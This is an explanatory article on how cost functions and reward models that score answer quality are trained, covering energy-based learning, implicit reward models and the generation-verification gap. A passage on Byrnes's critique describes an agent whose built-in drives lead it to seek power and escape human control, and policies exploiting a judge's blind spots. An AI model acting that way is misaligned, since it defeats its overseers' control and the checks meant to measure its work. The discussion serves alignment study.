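# Learning to judge answers: how a cost function for answer quality is trained, and why deep reasoning makes it hard

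## What does it mean to learn a cost function for answers?

A cost function for answers takes a question and a proposed answer and returns one number, low when the answer is good and high when it is bad. An AI system with a reliable cost function could compare its own attempts at a question, keep the best one, and learn from those attempts. Developers already train such functions for language models, the programs behind chatbots. The hard cases are questions where telling a right answer from a wrong one itself takes long reasoning.

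Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the idea on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He imagined a gigantic neural network with a single output, which is zero if an answer is good for the question and a large number if it is not. A system could then answer a question by searching for the answer that gives the lowest output. LeCun offered this as an alternative to ordinary language models, which use a fixed amount of computation for each word they produce, whether the question is simple or impossible. A search can run for longer when the problem is harder.

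LeCun at first set aside the question of how to train the system to measure whether an answer is good, saying "Now we ignore the issue for a moment". A couple of minutes later, Fridman returned to it and asked how one knows which answer is "better or worse based on deep reasoning". LeCun replied with a general recipe. You show the network questions paired with good answers, adjust it until it returns zero for them, and use some further method to keep the number high for everything else. That is a fair account of how to train the network, but it assumes somebody has already separated the good answers from the bad ones, and Fridman had asked how to do that.

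### One number under several names

The *policy* is the model we train to produce answers. Given a question x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. A *verifier* is a rule, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares answers.

Different research traditions use different names for the score. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) calls it an energy, a term from physics. An energy-based model assigns one number to every combination of values of its variables. To use the model, one fixes the observed variables and searches for values of the others that minimise the energy. Here the question x is observed, and the best answer is the y that minimises E(x, y).

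Reinforcement learning researchers speak of a reward, which they want to be high. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat the reward as the energy, or cost, with its sign reversed, so that r(x, y) = −E(x, y). In their account, r comes from a verifier that scores complete answers, which can be a trained network or a set of tests for a computer program. A trained network that scores answers is a *reward model*, though Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that many researchers call it a verifier model.

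| Name | Usual form | A good answer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or energy | a number, often zero or above | a low number |
| Reward | a number | a high number |
| Verifier score | pass or fail, or a probability of being correct | a pass, or a value near 1 |

Simple arithmetic converts a verifier's output into a cost. If the verifier returns a score r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then 1 − r gives LeCun's version of the cost, which is zero for a good answer. If it returns a probability p that the answer is correct, the cost can be −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

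The names do hide a difference in what the numbers mean. A probability of 0.9 describes one answer on its own. Many reward models instead learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that scores from the standard model of this type are meaningful only within one prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change their ranking, so such a score can pick out the best of ten bad answers without showing that all ten are bad. LeCun's requirement is stronger, because a good answer must have a cost of zero.

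### Training by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates it with a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. In each round, it reads the temperature, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to get more reward later. After many rounds, it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

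For a language model, Lambert explains, one question and one complete answer usually make up a round, and the reward applies to the answer as a whole. There is also no physical measurement, such as a room's temperature, on which to base the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward instead comes from a reward model, which the designers have trained to predict people's preferences between answers.

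Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one question, and the verifier gives 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. The average is 0.25. A common method subtracts the average from each score, which leaves 0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the six that failed. Training then makes the answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable, in proportion to those values. The policy learns about quality only through the scores, which don't show what was good about the two answers that passed.

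### Choosing an answer and training a model

A cost function for answers is used both to choose among candidate answers when someone asks a question and to supply the reward in training.

The simplest way to choose an answer is *best-of-N*, which means sampling N answers from the policy and keeping the one the judge scores highest. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early version for language models. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, had a trained verifier estimate the probability that each was correct, and returned the solution with the highest estimate. More elaborate methods also score unfinished answers, so the system can drop a line of reasoning that has gone wrong early and extend a better one.

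LeCun called this kind of generating and selecting "incredibly wasteful", because the model has to write out every candidate. He would prefer the system to adjust an internal representation of the answer step by step to lower the cost, and turn it into text only at the end. This requires a differentiable cost function, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in the representation changes the score. A neural network can serve as one, but a program that only reports whether an answer passed or failed can't guide this kind of search, because it doesn't show which small changes would help.

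On the second use, LeCun told Fridman that the reward model in RLHF is "basically exactly what this is", but that people were using it only for training, not for inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. That was too sweeping even in 2024, because verifiers were already used at inference in 2021. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses both uses, including systems in which a separate network rates many candidate answers and picks the best.

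Dai and Du show that the two uses can aim at the same target. Let π₀ be the policy before any of this begins. The target is a new distribution over answers:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The new policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. A smaller λ gives the reward more weight relative to the original policy.

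If a policy answers a certain question correctly 20% of the time, and a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to all others, the target distribution with λ = 1 puts about 40% of its probability on correct answers. With λ = 0.5 the share is about 65%, and as λ approaches zero it approaches 100%. A system can approach this limit by search. Sampling until an answer passes takes five attempts on average, and a batch of ten contains at least one correct answer about 89% of the time. Alternatively, developers can train the policy until a single sample follows the target distribution.

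The trade-off is mostly about when to use compute. Training takes a lot of compute once, so later questions need little, while search takes extra compute on every question. However, Dai and Du note that search can adapt to a new verifier without retraining the policy. A judge's error during search spoils the answer to one question, but an error during training changes the policy itself and can affect answers to questions that the judge never scored.

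### A sum, a proof and a treatment plan

The example above assumed a verifier that is always right. How much that assumes depends on the question.

To check an answer to the sum 4,817 + 2,696, a judge can do the addition and get 7,513, or compare the answer with a key. It has to find the final number in the text and treat "7513" and "7,513" as the same. How the policy got there doesn't matter, at least if the user wanted only the number.

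When the answer is a 20-page proof, the question already states the conclusion, so a judge has no final result to compare and must assess the argument itself. The judge has to know the definitions and earlier theorems that the proof relies on, check that each theorem applies where the author uses it, and notice what is missing. One false step on page 11 may invalidate the whole proof or may be fixable in a paragraph, and working out which can be a mathematical problem in itself. A known proof of the same theorem is of limited help, because a correct proof can take a completely different approach.

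LeCun's complaint about language models also applies to the network he proposed. If the network reads the question and answer once and outputs a number, the amount of computation it does depends only on its size and the length of the text. It does no more computation for a subtle proof than for a routine one of the same length. A judge for deep reasoning may therefore need some way to compute for longer on harder cases, as the policy does.

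A 74-year-old who takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat has just had a bleeding ulcer, and the doctors must decide whether and when to restart the drug. A judge of their plan would need to know the risk of a stroke without the drug, the risk of another bleed with it, and the patient's kidney function and other medicines. The judge would also need some idea of which danger the patient fears more. Some of this information is in the medical literature, some is in the patient's records, and some is unknown until someone asks the patient.

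More reasoning cannot supply facts that the judge does not have. Waiting to see how the patient does will not settle whether the plan was good either, because the patient may do well on a poor plan or badly on a sensible one, and nobody sees what would have happened under the other plan. Two competent doctors might also choose different plans without either being wrong. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, concludes that for tasks without a checkable answer, every reward function is a proxy for the quality we actually want. It counts medical reasoning among these tasks.

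The proof is hard to judge because checking it takes a lot of careful work, though everything the judge needs is available in principle. With the treatment plan, some of the necessary information is missing, and part of the standard depends on what the patient values. "Deep reasoning" in Fridman's question could cover both, but a method that helps with one may not help much with the other.

What the judge receives besides the question and the answer also matters. Liu and colleagues define a reward model broadly, so that its input can include a reference answer, meaning an answer already known to be correct, or an outside body of knowledge. With a reference answer, the judge can grade the sum by checking whether the two answers match. A clinical guideline would help with judging the treatment plan, but somebody would still have to decide whether it applies to this patient.

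### Where the score can come from

A network has to learn which answers are good, using a training signal from people, automatic checks or other models.

People can grade all three answers, but the time and expertise required vary widely. A teacher can mark the sum in seconds, a specialist might need days to check the proof, and the treatment plan needs a doctor with access to the patient's records. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, observe that direct human evaluation gets more expensive as chains of reasoning grow longer. When answers are near or beyond the limits of expert ability, graders may need a model's help to find the errors.

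Automatic checks are easy to repeat, and they supply the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Sources seem to disagree about whether such checks work for mathematical proofs, though they may mean different kinds of proof. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that one can run and check programs and mathematical proofs, but that "more often you need a human". *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists final answers in mathematics and unit tests in code as cases with an exact checker, and puts proofs among the cases without one. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, where every step follows explicit rules, but it cannot read the ordinary prose that most mathematicians write in. For the treatment plan, software could flag a dangerous dose or a clash between two drugs, but that would be far from enough to show that the plan is good.

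Other models can read prose and will score almost anything, including the treatment plan, but how useful a score is depends on the evidence behind it. Yang and colleagues sort training signals by this evidence. Some judges apply standards learned from human preferences or written criteria. Other methods score an answer without an outside standard, rewarding a model for being confident or for reaching the same answer repeatedly, so they give a high score to a mistake that the model makes consistently.

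The sources also mix in practice. A program may score answers automatically by comparing them with a key that a teacher wrote. Yang and colleagues point out that new questions still need human work, because each one needs its own key. A calculator can produce the key for a sum, but for the proof and the treatment plan, someone first has to do the judging that the cost function was supposed to learn.

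## How can a network be trained to give low cost to good answers and high cost to bad ones?

Energy-based learning is a family of methods for using answers already sorted into good and bad to train a function that can also score new answers. The recipe LeCun gave Fridman was a short version of it.

As before, the system answers a question x by searching for the answer y with the least energy E(x, y):

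ŷ = argmin E(x, y), over all possible y

If a question has several correct answers, they can share the lowest energy. In *Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture slides from the mid-2000s, LeCun lists four things to choose: the network's architecture, the search method, a loss function, and an optimiser that adjusts the network's parameters.

The loss is different from the energy. During training, the optimiser minimises the loss by changing the network. When the system later answers a question, the network stays fixed and the system changes the answer to minimise the energy. The slides end with the question of which loss functions will produce the desired behaviour.

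### Collapse

If the loss is just the energy of the good answers, a network can reach the minimum loss of zero by returning zero for every input. The function is then useless because every answer ties for best. Researchers call this *collapse*.

A network that predicts a single answer cannot collapse if the energy is the distance between that prediction and y, because only one y can have zero energy. However, LeCun (2022) points out that such a network learns to predict the average of all plausible outcomes. Averaging makes predicted images blurry, and it would be worse for proofs, since the average of two correct proofs is not a proof. More flexible networks can represent several good answers, but they need a way to keep the energy high for all other answers.

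### Raising the energy of bad answers

*Contrastive* training shows the network bad answers as well as good ones. Take the question "How many prime numbers are there between 10 and 20?" The answer is 4 (the primes are 11, 13, 17 and 19). Suppose an untrained network gives four candidate answers the energies in the second column below.

| Answer | Before training | Collapse | Contrastive training | Fixed total |
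|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

At first, the network prefers 5. A common contrastive loss, the hinge loss, requires each bad answer to have an energy at least m higher than the good one:

loss = max(0, m + E(x, good) − E(x, bad))

With m = 1, the loss is 1.2 for the pair 4 and 5, and 0.9 for the pair 4 and 3. It is zero for 4 and 40 because the gap is already 1.5. Training lowers the energy of 4 and raises the energies of 5 and 3 until both gaps reach 1, as in the fourth column. The hinge loss depends only on the gaps, so a developer who wants the good answer to have an energy of exactly zero has to add another term to the loss.

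If the developer had used only 40 as a bad answer, the loss would have been zero from the start, and the network would still prefer 5. The main weakness of contrastive training is that it can leave a low cost on bad answers the network was never shown. An answer of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷ forms, so training can include only a tiny fraction of the bad ones. The standard loss for training reward models on human preferences is also contrastive and has the same problem.

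In practice, developers look for bad answers that the network is likely to mistake for good ones. Dai and Du describe a search system trained this way. A language model slightly alters a query so that a different document becomes the right match, and the network can't do well if it ignores the query's details. For difficult reasoning, the most useful bad answers would be ones such as proofs with one subtle mistake, but people also find these the hardest to label.

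Pushing the costs of good and bad answers too far apart causes another problem. LeCun warns in his 2022 slides that maximum likelihood, a standard way to train probabilistic models, tends to make the low-energy region an infinitely deep and narrow canyon. A search that follows the slope downhill gets little guidance outside the canyon. A hinge loss is gentler because it stops pushing once the gap between the costs is wide enough.

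### Limiting the room for low energy

*Regularised* training, which LeCun prefers, limits how many answers can have low energy. Suppose the network's four energies in the toy example must add up to 5. If training lowers the energy of the answer 4 from 0.9 to 0, the other three energies must rise by a total of 0.9, and nobody has to name a bad answer. The last column of the table shows one possible result. But the limit does not determine how the increase is divided. The network could add all of it to the answer 40 and leave the answer 5 at 0.7.

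The old method of k-means clustering works on a similar principle. It places k points among the data, and the energy of y is its squared distance to the nearest point. Wherever training moves the points, only k values of y can have zero energy. Newer methods restrict how much information an internal variable can carry, or penalise a network whose internal representations barely differ between examples.

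LeCun's examples come mostly from images and speech, and it's less clear how well the approach would suit long arguments. A proof with a wrong sign on page 11 is almost identical to the correct proof, so a rule that keeps low energy close to the training examples may well give both low energy. Contrastive training can at least include that particular error as a bad example, if somebody has found it.

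### Improving an answer before writing it

The energy can also guide the search. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described a system in which one network turns the question into a representation, which is a list of numbers, and another predicts a representation z of the answer. This first guess may be poor if the question needs complicated reasoning, so the system improves it by gradient descent, repeating the step

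z ← z − α ∇E(x, z)

The gradient ∇E(x, z) gives the direction in which a small change to z raises the energy fastest, so subtracting it moves z toward lower energy, with α setting the step size. A fairly simple decoder then turns the final z into text. LeCun notes that z doesn't depend on the language of the text.

Suppose z is a single number, the energy is (z − 3)², and the search starts at z = 0 with α = 0.25. The first step moves z to 1.5 and lowers the energy from 9 to 2.25. The second step moves z to 2.25 and lowers the energy to about 0.56.

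This energy has only one minimum. A learned energy over thousands of numbers can have many local minima, and gradient descent settles in whichever one it reaches. If training has left a minimum at a wrong answer and descent settles there, more steps won't help.

### Who decides what is good

These methods train the function once the answers have been labeled. In the toy example, I could label the answers because I can count primes. If a grader wrongly accepts a flawed proof, training lowers the energy of that proof and probably of similar ones, and the mistake doesn't show up in the loss.

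LeCun's 2022 architecture includes a source of labels for agents that act in the world. Its designers hard-wire an "intrinsic cost" that measures the agent's discomfort, and a trainable critic learns from past episodes to predict future values of that cost. This is plausible for a robot's battery level or temperature, but it is much less clear how to hard-wire the quality of a treatment plan.

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with social ones such as pleasure at seeing people happy. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes argues that the non-social drives would give an agent reasons to seek power and escape human control, for instance to make sure it can always recharge.

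Byrnes also argues that nobody knows how to write the social drives as code. One could ask people to rate video frames for how happy the humans in them look, train a network on the ratings, and freeze it inside the agent. But the agent would search for whatever scores well, including inputs unlike anything the raters saw. The critic's predictions could fail in the same way. So could a cost function for answers, because it is also a learned approximation of human judgement, and the system searches for answers that it rates well.

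Byrnes argues that leaving out the dangerous drives may not work, because an agent may need curiosity to function at all, and many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, create the same incentives. LeCun's paper keeps the cost fixed to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but this would preserve a bad cost function as well as a good one. On the podcast, LeCun accepted that an objective may not match what one really wants, and said reinforcement learning could adjust it. Such an adjustment could correct the critic, but not the intrinsic cost, which is meant never to change.

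### A language model's own probabilities

An ordinary language model contains a kind of energy function. It gives a probability to every possible answer, and the negative log of that probability, −log π(y | x), is low for probable answers and high for improbable ones. LeCun pointed out to Fridman that this also prevents collapse, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so raising one lowers others.

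As a measure of quality, this is crude, because a popular misconception can be more probable than the truth. A better score compares the model before and after training. Dai and Du rearrange the formula for the target distribution from the previous section into

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this cancellation to train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The trained policy is also an *implicit reward model*, which scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it.

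Suppose λ = 1 and training raises one answer's probability from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 10% to 5%. Their scores are about 0.69 and −0.69. The first answer ranks higher, although the model is still more likely to write the second.

An *explicit* reward model instead adds a small scoring output to the language model's internal representation of the question and answer. Earlier studies had found that implicit models usually perform worse on new answers. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why, using the same language models, data and loss for both types.

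Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them, which is often harder. This contradicts one suggested explanation, that the model has to learn both. An implicit model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the total probability of correct answers has risen by a factor of no more than exp(δ/λ), which is about 7.4 when δ = 2λ. A model that originally found a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore learn to score every correct answer above every incorrect one while still finding a correct answer only about seven times in a billion.

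One test used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, but it could not generate any valid routes, even for the networks of points it had trained on.

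Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to sensitivity to wording. In an explicit model, training on one answer changes another's score according to how similar their internal representations are, and these largely reflect meaning. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one word can lower that of a synonym that would fit in the same place, so a good answer in different words may get a lower score.

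| Test (share of pairs ranked correctly; guessing gives 50%) | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles in new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Simple agree or disagree answers, reworded | 100% | 1.9% |
| Chat answers similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code answers, after training on chat | 62.1% | 72.0% |
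| Maths answers from another dataset, after training on maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |

The 1.9% is much worse than guessing, so training had pushed the reworded answers in the wrong direction. That matters for judging proofs, because mathematicians can write the same argument in many ways. But the implicit models did better than those with a separate scoring output when the researchers trained on chat and tested on maths and code. The researchers leave the reason for future work. The largest model they used had eight billion parameters.

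### How energy-based reasoning has fared

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, built language models that predict each token by gradient descent. The model starts from a random prediction and adjusts it over several steps to lower its energy, or cost. Training compares the result with the actual next token, then changes the energy function so that the same descent would end closer to that token. This method doesn't require collecting bad answers.

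They found that these models improved up to 35% faster than a standard design as training grew. Extra steps per token improved their predictions by up to 29%, while the standard model could not use extra computation on a single token. However, the models were too small to solve many reasoning problems, so the researchers mostly measured how much probability the models gave to the correct text. Low energy here also means that a token is a likely continuation of the text, which doesn't make it correct.

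A more modest approach keeps the ordinary language model and uses a small energy model to rank its chains of reasoning. *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does this with EORM, and shows how to read an ordinary classifier's output as an energy. In practice, this ranking method is close to the best-of-N selection that developers were already using in 2021.

Two attempts in 2026 to search over internal representations, as LeCun proposed, had opposite results. In one, *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026), steadily lowering the energy reduced accuracy on small logic problems from about 95% to about 56%. Johansson mainly blames the decoder, which had trained only on the original representations and could not decode the altered ones. The energy function had also received no information about whether the decoded answers were right. On arithmetic,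 energy and error were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.073.

In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) trained the parts of their system together. They decode an answer at several points during the descent and compare each one with the known solution, so training favors an energy whose slope leads to correct answers. Training also makes the search settle when the answer is right and keep moving when it is wrong.

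The model has only 1.8 million parameters, but it solved 99.4% of a set of very hard sudoku puzzles on the first attempt. Picking the lowest-energy result from five attempts raised this to 99.9%. When the researchers replaced gradient descent on the energy with a directly learned update, accuracy in a comparable version fell from 99.0% to 60.1%, so using the energy clearly helped.

This is good evidence that LeCun's kind of search can work. It doesn't show that a network can learn to judge answers that are hard to check, because the model learned from sudoku puzzles with known solutions, and a few lines of code can check a finished grid. Chen and colleagues tested only structured puzzles and left open whether the method extends to language.

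The best-known commercial attempt is Kona 1.0, which the San Francisco company Logical Intelligence launched in January 2026. Payne (2026), in *Logical unveils Energy-Based Reasoning*, reports that LeCun became founding chair of the company's research board and that the company planned pilots in energy, manufacturing and semiconductors. Chief executive Eve Bodnia called Kona "the first credible signs of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

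Logical Intelligence's *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning* explains that Kona produces a whole chain of reasoning at once and can score unfinished chains, which helps it find the step that broke a rule. That would be valuable for long proofs. But the public demonstration was a sudoku contest against language models, which is weak evidence for a claim about general intelligence. The company's own *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes language models as strong where useful planning happens through language.

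In March 2024, LeCun expected many systems that can plan their answers to appear over the next few years, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time. Systems that reason at length have since appeared, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but they are autoregressive language models that use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens before they answer. The leading systems still reason this way at the end of 2026, so LeCun has been wrong about the blueprint so far.

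Gladstone and colleagues object that the training behind such models seems to work only where rules can easily check the answers, as in maths and coding. Their own method avoids this limit by learning from ordinary text, but the energy then measures plausibility rather than correctness. The sudoku model learns correctness, but it needed the solutions to do so.

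## Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

Checking a sudoku solution is much easier than producing one. Solving a hard grid can mean trying hundreds of possibilities, while checking a finished one means looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. If all questions were like this, a simple rule could score answers for training, and nobody would need to learn a cost function.

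The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model can check answers and how well it can produce them. A model can learn from its own attempts when checking them is easy, but if checking is as hard as solving, it may not recognise a solution to a problem it can't solve.

### Answers that are easy to check

Factoring is a more extreme case than sudoku. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this asymmetry.

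A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, rather than like 2ⁿ. For the question of whether a sudoku has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. The class P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, which would mean that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking it.

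The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), turned this difference into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make a task easy to train on. For the sum, the proof and the treatment plan discussed earlier, they come out roughly like this:

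| Wei's condition | Sum | Proof in prose | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | yes | mostly | often not |
| A check takes seconds | yes | no | no |
| Many checks can run at once | yes | only with many experts | only with many doctors |
| The check closely tracks quality | yes | if the experts are careful | poorly |
| It is easy to rank answers from better to worse | only by averaging over many sums | partly | partly |

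As evidence, Wei points out that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. This is weaker support than it seems, because researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to score, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks to compare them with.

Wei's law also doesn't imply that most tasks are easy to check, and he lists several that aren't. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. The treatment plan is more like the diet than the sudoku, because it is hard to check.

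People can sometimes make checking easier by doing work in advance. A good set of tests lets a programmer check code without reading it, and an answer key lets anyone mark a competition problem at a glance, but nobody has an answer key for an unsolved problem.

Proposed answers to some unsolved problems can be scored without an answer key. Wei's example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. Google's AlphaEvolve works on this kind of problem by proposing solutions and measuring them. A computer can do the measuring exactly, so the system doesn't need a learned judge.

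### Answers that are hard to check

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people's intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing it comes from NP, a class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. In his view, NP shows only that checking is easier than solving for problems that are easy to check.

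His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

A commenter on the post gives a less exotic example. Anyone can produce a semiprime by multiplying two primes together. But given only a 2,000-digit number, it may be practically impossible to tell whether it is a semiprime without factoring it. This reverses Cook's example: producing is easier than checking because the producer can choose a convenient number, while the checker must handle any number they are given.

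Other commenters object that an answer should come with its evidence. Whoever multiplied the two primes can provide them, which makes the answer quick to check. A judge could reject any program that comes without an easy-to-follow proof that it halts. Similarly, a judge of mathematical proofs could reject any proof that skips too many steps.

One commenter compares the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Wentworth replies that this doesn't work against an adversary, who would look for answers that seem clearly fine but aren't. A policy in training can produce such answers without bad intentions, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly.

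They also disagree about everyday cases. The commenter says that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth answers that reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He suspects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The commenter replies that nobody would write papers under that threat either, and that a meaningful chance of catching a problem is enough for delegating work to AI.

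The most useful part of the exchange is about security flaws in software. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has one, but once someone points to a flaw, others can usually confirm it, by carrying out the attack if necessary. Another commenter notes, however, that fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't show that none remain.

The same is true of proofs. If one reader says that the step on page 11 is false, a second reader can check that specific claim. But when a cost function returns zero for a proof, that amounts to a claim that every step is correct.

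I think the disagreement mostly depends on whether answers can include evidence that the judge can follow, and how much we lose by rejecting those that don't. For mathematics, the loss may be small, since a correct proof can usually be written out in more detail. For the treatment plan, it would be large, because the missing evidence may not exist. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth's best guess is that this disagreement is the main difference between his views on AI and those of Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. He describes Christiano as thinking that checking solutions is generally easy.

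### When right answers are rare

Even a good judge can be unreliable if most of the answers it sees are wrong. Take a judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and give it 10,000 answers:

| Share of answers that are right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
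| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

In general, if p is the share of answers that are right, and the judge accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

When only one answer in a hundred is right, this judge would have to accept no more than about one in every 2,000 wrong answers for about 95% of the answers it accepts to be right.

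Success can be rare on hard problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. If the model had answered every problem, and exactly those 372 answers were right, the judge in the table would have accepted about 353 right answers and 181 wrong ones.

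OpenAI's actual selection was much better than that. As of October 10, it had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. But 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so OpenAI didn't have to rely only on a judge reading prose.

False positives do the most damage when someone needs a single answer. If only 1% of answers are right, five out of six accepted answers would be wrong. False positives do less harm in training if the judge's mistakes are random, because a right answer is still 19 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so right answers become more common. But if the judge always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common too.

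### Checking more than once

An obvious remedy is to check each answer twice and keep only those that pass both times. Suppose the judge's errors on the second check are independent of those on the first. In the 1% case, about 90 right answers and 25 wrong ones remain, so 78% of the accepted answers are right. A third independent check raises that share to about 99%.

Independence means that, among wrong answers, passing the first check doesn't make an answer more likely to pass the second. This is often false. If the 495 wrong answers passed because a plausible phrase obscures the mistake in each, the same judge may pass all of them again, leaving the share at 16%. If the second check rejects half of them, the share rises only to about 27%.

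Different judges should have less in common than repeated checks by one judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that combines many reward models and language-model judges. A simple average works poorly because some judges are much better than others. Weighting 33 judges by their accuracy beat the simple average by up to 11.2 percentage points, but measuring that accuracy required many labeled answers.

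Weaver instead estimates each judge's accuracy mostly from how often the judges agree. If two judges err independently, then

P(both accept) = p·a₁a₂ + (1 − p)·b₁b₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the rates at which they accept right answers, and b₁ and b₂ the rates for wrong ones. Anyone can count how often both accept. Weaver estimates p from a small labeled sample, about 1% of the questions, and finds the accuracies that best fit the equations for all pairs of judges.

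Saad-Falcon and colleagues used Weaver to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, and reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason, scored 86.7%. So combining weak judges can help a lot. But two judges that both favour long answers will also agree often, and a method that assumes the judges are independent can treat their shared bias as accuracy.

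Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" in a different sense. If at least one of a model's sampled answers is right for 90% of questions, but the system picks a right one for only 70%, the gap is 20 points. A large gap in their sense means the judge is missing good answers, while in the more common sense it means the model is better at checking answers than at producing them.

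### What models can recognise

Facts most clearly show the gap between judging and producing answers, in the usual sense. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish this factual gap from the computational one in problems such as factoring, and from an aesthetic one, as when people recognise great prose they could never write. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training, but it reopened when the models then trained on unrelated facts, because they forgot how to produce the answers faster than how to recognise them.

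Davidson and colleagues then replaced some of the facts with new versions. When asked a question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the old and the new. That would be a serious fault in a judge of treatment plans, since medical advice changes and newer texts don't always mention what they replace.

Similarly, the leading commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise share prices and basketball scores that they couldn't recall, especially for older dates with less coverage. They never became reliable at both recalling and recognising winning lottery numbers, which get little coverage.

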